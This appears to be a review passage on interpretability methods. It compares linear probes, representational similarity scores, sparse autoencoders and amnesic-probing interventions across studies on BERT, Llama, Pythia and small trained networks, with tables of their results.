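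The three readouts also pointed in very different directions. In Llama, the average absolute cosine similarity between the mean-difference and covariance-corrected directions was 0.022, not far above the 0.012 expected for two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The covariance-corrected direction was closer to the logistic regression direction, at 0.296. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the three directions as perpendicular to the same boundary, but a flat boundary has only one perpendicular direction, so the readouts must use different boundaries. The best layer was also different for each readout, at 14 for the mean difference, 20 for logistic regression and 26 for the covariance-corrected readout.

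The most accurate direction was not the most useful for changing Llama's behaviour. On four of the conflicts, the model followed the system prompt in 13% of its coherent responses. Adding the covariance-corrected direction, which separated the classes best at that layer, to the model's vectors raised this only to 16%. Adding the average of four logistic-regression directions, each trained on one conflict, raised it to 53%.

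## Tests in which features are known or removed

When a probe and a distance-based test disagree about the same vectors, the vectors alone can't show which is right. Even when two methods agree, both may be wrong because they share a weakness. The common similarity scores, for example, are closely related. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a high linear CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity, and explains why RSA and CKA usually rise and fall together. If all three scores give little weight to the same small but important distinction, they will agree even though none of them detects it.

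Researchers can learn more from a test if they know the correct answer in advance. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used vowels, which phoneticians can place in a plane defined by two resonances of the vocal tract. Standard signal processing recovers these resonances from a recording without a neural network. They compared the distances between vowels in that plane with the distances in 27 representations, across 15 languages. The median RSA score was 0.90 for models pre-trained on speech or other audio, 0.85 for spectral features that involve no learning, and 0.50 for untrained networks.

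RSA, CKA and Procrustes put the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. But all three scores depend on which vowels the researcher selects. In English, the average advantage of pre-trained models over spectral features was 0.0545, and estimates of that advantage from two random sets of five vowels differed by 0.146 on average. Comparing the three scores couldn't reveal this problem, because they are all computed from the same vowels. The known answer comes from software that tracks the resonances, and if that software made the same mistake every time, its measurements would still look reliable.

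### Networks that compute two features equally well

The vowel plane shows how sounds are arranged, but not which features a network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) knew which features their networks computed because they had trained the networks to compute them. In their simplest experiment, they trained a four-layer MLP with 32 binary inputs to output two statistically independent features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. By the end of training, the network output both features with perfect accuracy on held-out inputs.

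They then took the vectors from the layer just before the output and measured how much of their variance each feature explained. To do this, they used linear regression to predict each vector from the feature's value, and calculated

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the predictions) / (total variance of the vectors).

The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%, although the network computed both without error.

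A linear probe should find no such difference. The network's own output layer reads both features from these vectors using weighted sums, so a linear probe with enough examples could do the same. Linear CKA gives a very different result. Suppose that each feature varies along its own direction and that the other 45% of the variance is spread thinly over many directions. The CKA between the vectors and a feature's labels is then the feature's share of the variance divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared shares:

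- easy feature: 0.50 / √(0.50² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.995
- hard feature: 0.05 / √(0.50² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.10

In this experiment, a high probe score for the easy feature doesn't show that the network learned it, because a linear readout could recover that feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

Lampinen and colleagues found two reasons for the imbalance. First, the network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and that feature's share of the variance kept growing while the network learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Second, a network can compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one, and it may encode intermediate steps instead of the final odd-or-even answer. When they trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every combination of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

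Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier features generally explained more variance in the decoder.

Simple features aren't always the most strongly represented. Image networks without shortcut connections between layers represented colour most strongly, while ResNets, which have such connections, represented shape most strongly. Both kinds of network learned shape more slowly than any other feature. When each picture contained three objects instead of one, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming it is always towards the simpler feature.

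### How unequal variance misleads common analyses

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, explains how such differences in variance can mislead an analysis. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which vectors vary most, and researchers often plot the first two. In the two-feature network, this plot shows two clean clusters for the easy feature and no visible trace of the hard one. The 2024 experiments also tested the network after discarding all but the top components. Two components were enough for perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four.

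Regression has a similar problem. A model that encoded only the easy feature could predict over half of the variance in the two-feature network's vectors. Neuroscientists often judge a model's predictions of brain activity against a ceiling set by how well one person's activity predicts another's. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this ceiling can be too low, because two brains may carry out the same computation with incompatible patterns of activity. A model could then reach the ceiling without capturing that computation.

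RSA produced the strangest results. By this measure, networks trained on both features were very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same set of hard features were less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. Results were similar when the 2024 study used cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance.

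Trained probes can inherit the bias if the labels are ambiguous. In another of the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the network's vectors to predict a new label that both features predicted equally well. When both predicted it very well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature. A probe for a complex property may likewise learn a simpler property correlated with it, even when the vectors encode both.

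The follow-up also describes an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, it can combine two encrypted numbers to produce an encrypted sum, which only someone with the key can read. Every intermediate value contains the information that the next step needs, but in a form designed to resist decoding. Ordinary probes and distance-based tests would probably miss this information, even though the system uses it throughout. The example shows only that this is possible. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical constraints may push trained networks towards simpler formats.

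They doubt that a better similarity score would solve the problem. A score that ignored variance would give noise as much weight as signal, and in the two-feature network all but two dimensions are irrelevant to the output. Interventions help confirm that a network uses a feature. In the 2024 study, shifting the vectors along a feature's direction flipped the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the other, except when the shift was extremely large. But researchers usually choose which directions to test with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test the features those methods miss.

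### Do similarity scores track what a network can do?

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) argues that a similarity score should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to those that don't. Its first check compared copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed used for pre-training. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a weighted average of canonical correlations, put layer 7 of one copy farther from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA was much better at matching corresponding layers.

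For the second check, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those with the least variance. For each score, they noted when the measured change exceeded the difference between models trained from two random seeds. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for film-review sentiment had often fallen well below its initial 80% (chance was 50%).

| Score | Components deleted before the score registered the damage | Probe accuracy at that point |
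|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA was so insensitive because the largest components dominate it.

To make the test quantitative, they took the most accurate representation in each set as the reference, then correlated the other representations' distance from it with the difference in accuracy. A high correlation means that the score tracks function well. The table gives rank correlations for five of their six tests on BERT models.

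| What varied between representations | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pre-training seed | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Deleted components and pre-training seed | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading inference problems | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Problems with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
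| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Problems with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Ding and colleagues favour Procrustes because it was never far behind the best score. Its advantage is small, with an average correlation over all six language tests of 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. The tests in the first two rows use a linear probe as the standard of truth, so they can't show whether a similarity score is better than a probe. The tests in the last three rows measure the whole network's accuracy on unusual problems, and their correlations are much lower.

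CKA can also change when a network's behaviour barely changes. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that researchers could produce CKA scores they had chosen in advance.

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of their six tests check whether networks with different outputs also have different representations. For three others, they trained groups of networks in different ways and checked whether networks in the same group look more alike than networks in different groups. In one of these, the groups differ in how often a clue added to the data reveals the correct label. The last test checks whether nearby layers look more similar than distant ones.

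The next table gives results for BERT on film-review sentiment. Jaccard similarity measures how much the items' sets of nearest neighbours overlap. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations, signed so that higher is better. The other three rows measure how well similarity identifies pairs from the same group, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
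|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.14 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Differences in output probabilities | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.54 |
| Groups with different shares of random labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Groups with planted clues of different reliability | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Groups with different amounts of altered training data | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
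| Order of layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

On the group tests, random guessing would score about 0.17 with five groups of five networks and 0.44 with two groups, so many of these results are unimpressive. PWCCA ordered the layers perfectly but did worst of the five measures on every other test. A researcher who validated it only on layers would therefore have overestimated its reliability.

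Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Results also varied within the same test. CKA, RSA, Procrustes and Jaccard similarity all separated the planted-clue groups perfectly on an image network, but scored between 0.38 and 0.64 on BERT. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what the networks learn. Two networks that behave identically may work differently inside, and a measure that correctly detected the difference would then score lower. Most of their tests also use only the last layer.

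### Probes and sparse features on known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on concepts they had built into the text. They generated about 382,000 sentences from a grammar that set each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They could also make two concepts occur together more often, for example by making most sentences about science positive. They ran the sentences through the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and looked for the probe output or SAE feature that correlated best with each concept.

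Probes recovered the concepts substantially better than SAEs until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. This is unsurprising, because only the probes had the labels. The SAEs still did well on several standard measures. Most of their features responded to a single concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept from the features. But the information about each concept was usually spread over several features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

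These results suggested that changing one feature should affect only one concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the best SAE feature for a concept to five times its maximum value and measured the effect on every concept at the model's last layer. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, SAE type and training data. At 0.25, the sum of the unintended effects is four times the intended effect, though that sum covers seven to nine other concept values.

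Changing two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features didn't interfere with each other. Each one still affected several concepts, which shows that a feature that correlates with only one concept in the input can have much broader effects when researchers change it. The experiment has a limitation similar to Ding and colleagues', because it measured these effects with probes on the last layer rather than in the text that the models would have written.

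### Properties that an encoder doesn't need

Knowing that a concept is in the input doesn't show whether the encoder uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) studied this by training encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using data that made a property useless for the task. For one training set, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help to distinguish the answers. They compared this with an equally large sample of the original data, and repeated the comparison for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

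The table gives the accuracy of MLP probes on a recurrent encoder that averaged its vectors over the sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Pre-trained word vectors, ordinary data | Pre-trained word vectors, property held constant | Random starting word vectors, ordinary data | Random starting word vectors, property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
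| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding a property constant in training made almost no difference to probe accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when the encoders had to learn word vectors from scratch, so much of the information came from the pre-trained vectors. Even then, the probes did better than chance, and holding the property constant still made little difference. The relevant words in the probes' training and test sets didn't overlap, so the probes couldn't have succeeded by memorising them.

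These experiments are limited because training an encoder only on past-tense sentences removes the incentive to learn tense without adding one to discard it. The automatic tense labels also matched the standard ones only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences may have remained in the training data.

A second experiment avoids both problems. Ravichander and colleagues trained an encoder to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* into a random half of the strings, so its presence had nothing to do with the answer. Probes could still detect *c* well above chance. The probes' accuracy fell when the encoder had fewer units, while the encoder's accuracy on the main task stayed the same. An encoder with spare capacity may therefore keep information that its task doesn't require.

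### Removing a property from BERT

If an encoder uses a property, removing it should change the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors so that they no longer vary along the directions the probe uses.
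3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors, and repeat until a probe does no better than always choosing the most common label.
4. Pass the projected vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and compare its accuracy with the original.

The experiment had two controls. The first removed the same number of directions, chosen at random, to measure the damage from losing any directions at all. The second gave BERT the property's true value and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, losing the property was enough to explain the damage.

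BERT's last layer has 768 dimensions. Its original word-prediction accuracy in this experiment was high, about 94%, because BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With the property restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
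| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

A probe could find phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, yet removing the information about them slightly improved BERT's predictions. Removing the broad part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing the same number of random directions did. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (about 0.09, p = 0.87). They conclude that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the network uses the information later.

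The phrase boundaries support that conclusion better than the correlation does. With only six properties, a rank correlation has to be close to 0.9 to be significant at the usual level. The correlation also depends on how we measure the probe's success. Probe accuracy for named entities is high mainly because 86% of the words share one label. If we rank the properties by how much the probe improves on always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the loss in word accuracy rises to 0.77. The study therefore shows that a decodable property can be unimportant to the last step of prediction, but it covers too few properties to show that probe scores are generally a poor guide to which properties the model uses.

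The results also changed when BERT had to predict hidden words, as it had during training. Its accuracy was about 57% before anything was removed. Removing information about phrase ends lowered this by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4 points, so the information may have had a small role. Removing information about the broad part of speech reduced accuracy much more on some words than on others. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

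The layer where a probe worked best wasn't always the one where removal did the most damage. For hidden words, removing the broad part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract it accurately only towards the last layers. *Refit the Probe* found a similar mismatch in newer models. In every pre-trained model it tested, the probe worked best at a different layer from the one where deleting its direction did the most damage.

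### What removal damages and what it leaves behind

In the experiment on grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. Restoring the true relations brought accuracy back only to 74%, so INLP had also destroyed other information. When words were hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after both random and targeted removal, so that test provides no evidence that BERT used grammatical relations.

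More precise methods reduce this problem. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the comparison on three properties. For two of them, random removal did more harm than INLP, so the INLP results gave no evidence that the model used those properties. This did not happen with mean projection, which removes the differences between the class averages, or with LEACE, another linear method. For all three properties, giving the model the property's true value also restored word prediction better after these methods than after INLP.

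Removal can also be incomplete. INLP stops when a linear probe can no longer predict the property, but non-linear traces may remain, and later layers can make the property linearly predictable again. When Elazar and colleagues removed the broad part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers while the words were visible, new probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The network could therefore still use a property whose removal has little effect on the output, because later layers may have recovered it.

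After directions are removed from a model's vectors, the original probe can miss information that is still linearly decodable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed directions associated with the language of a text. The original probe's accuracy fell almost to chance in some settings, but a probe retrained on the altered vectors identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy in every setting. *Refit the Probe* recommends retraining the probe before interpreting the effect of a removal.

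Even a clear change in the output can be misleading. In *Beyond Accuracy*, removing language directions sometimes seemed to improve reasoning, but most of these gains came when the model stopped answering in the requested language. Measuring only accuracy would not have revealed this side effect.
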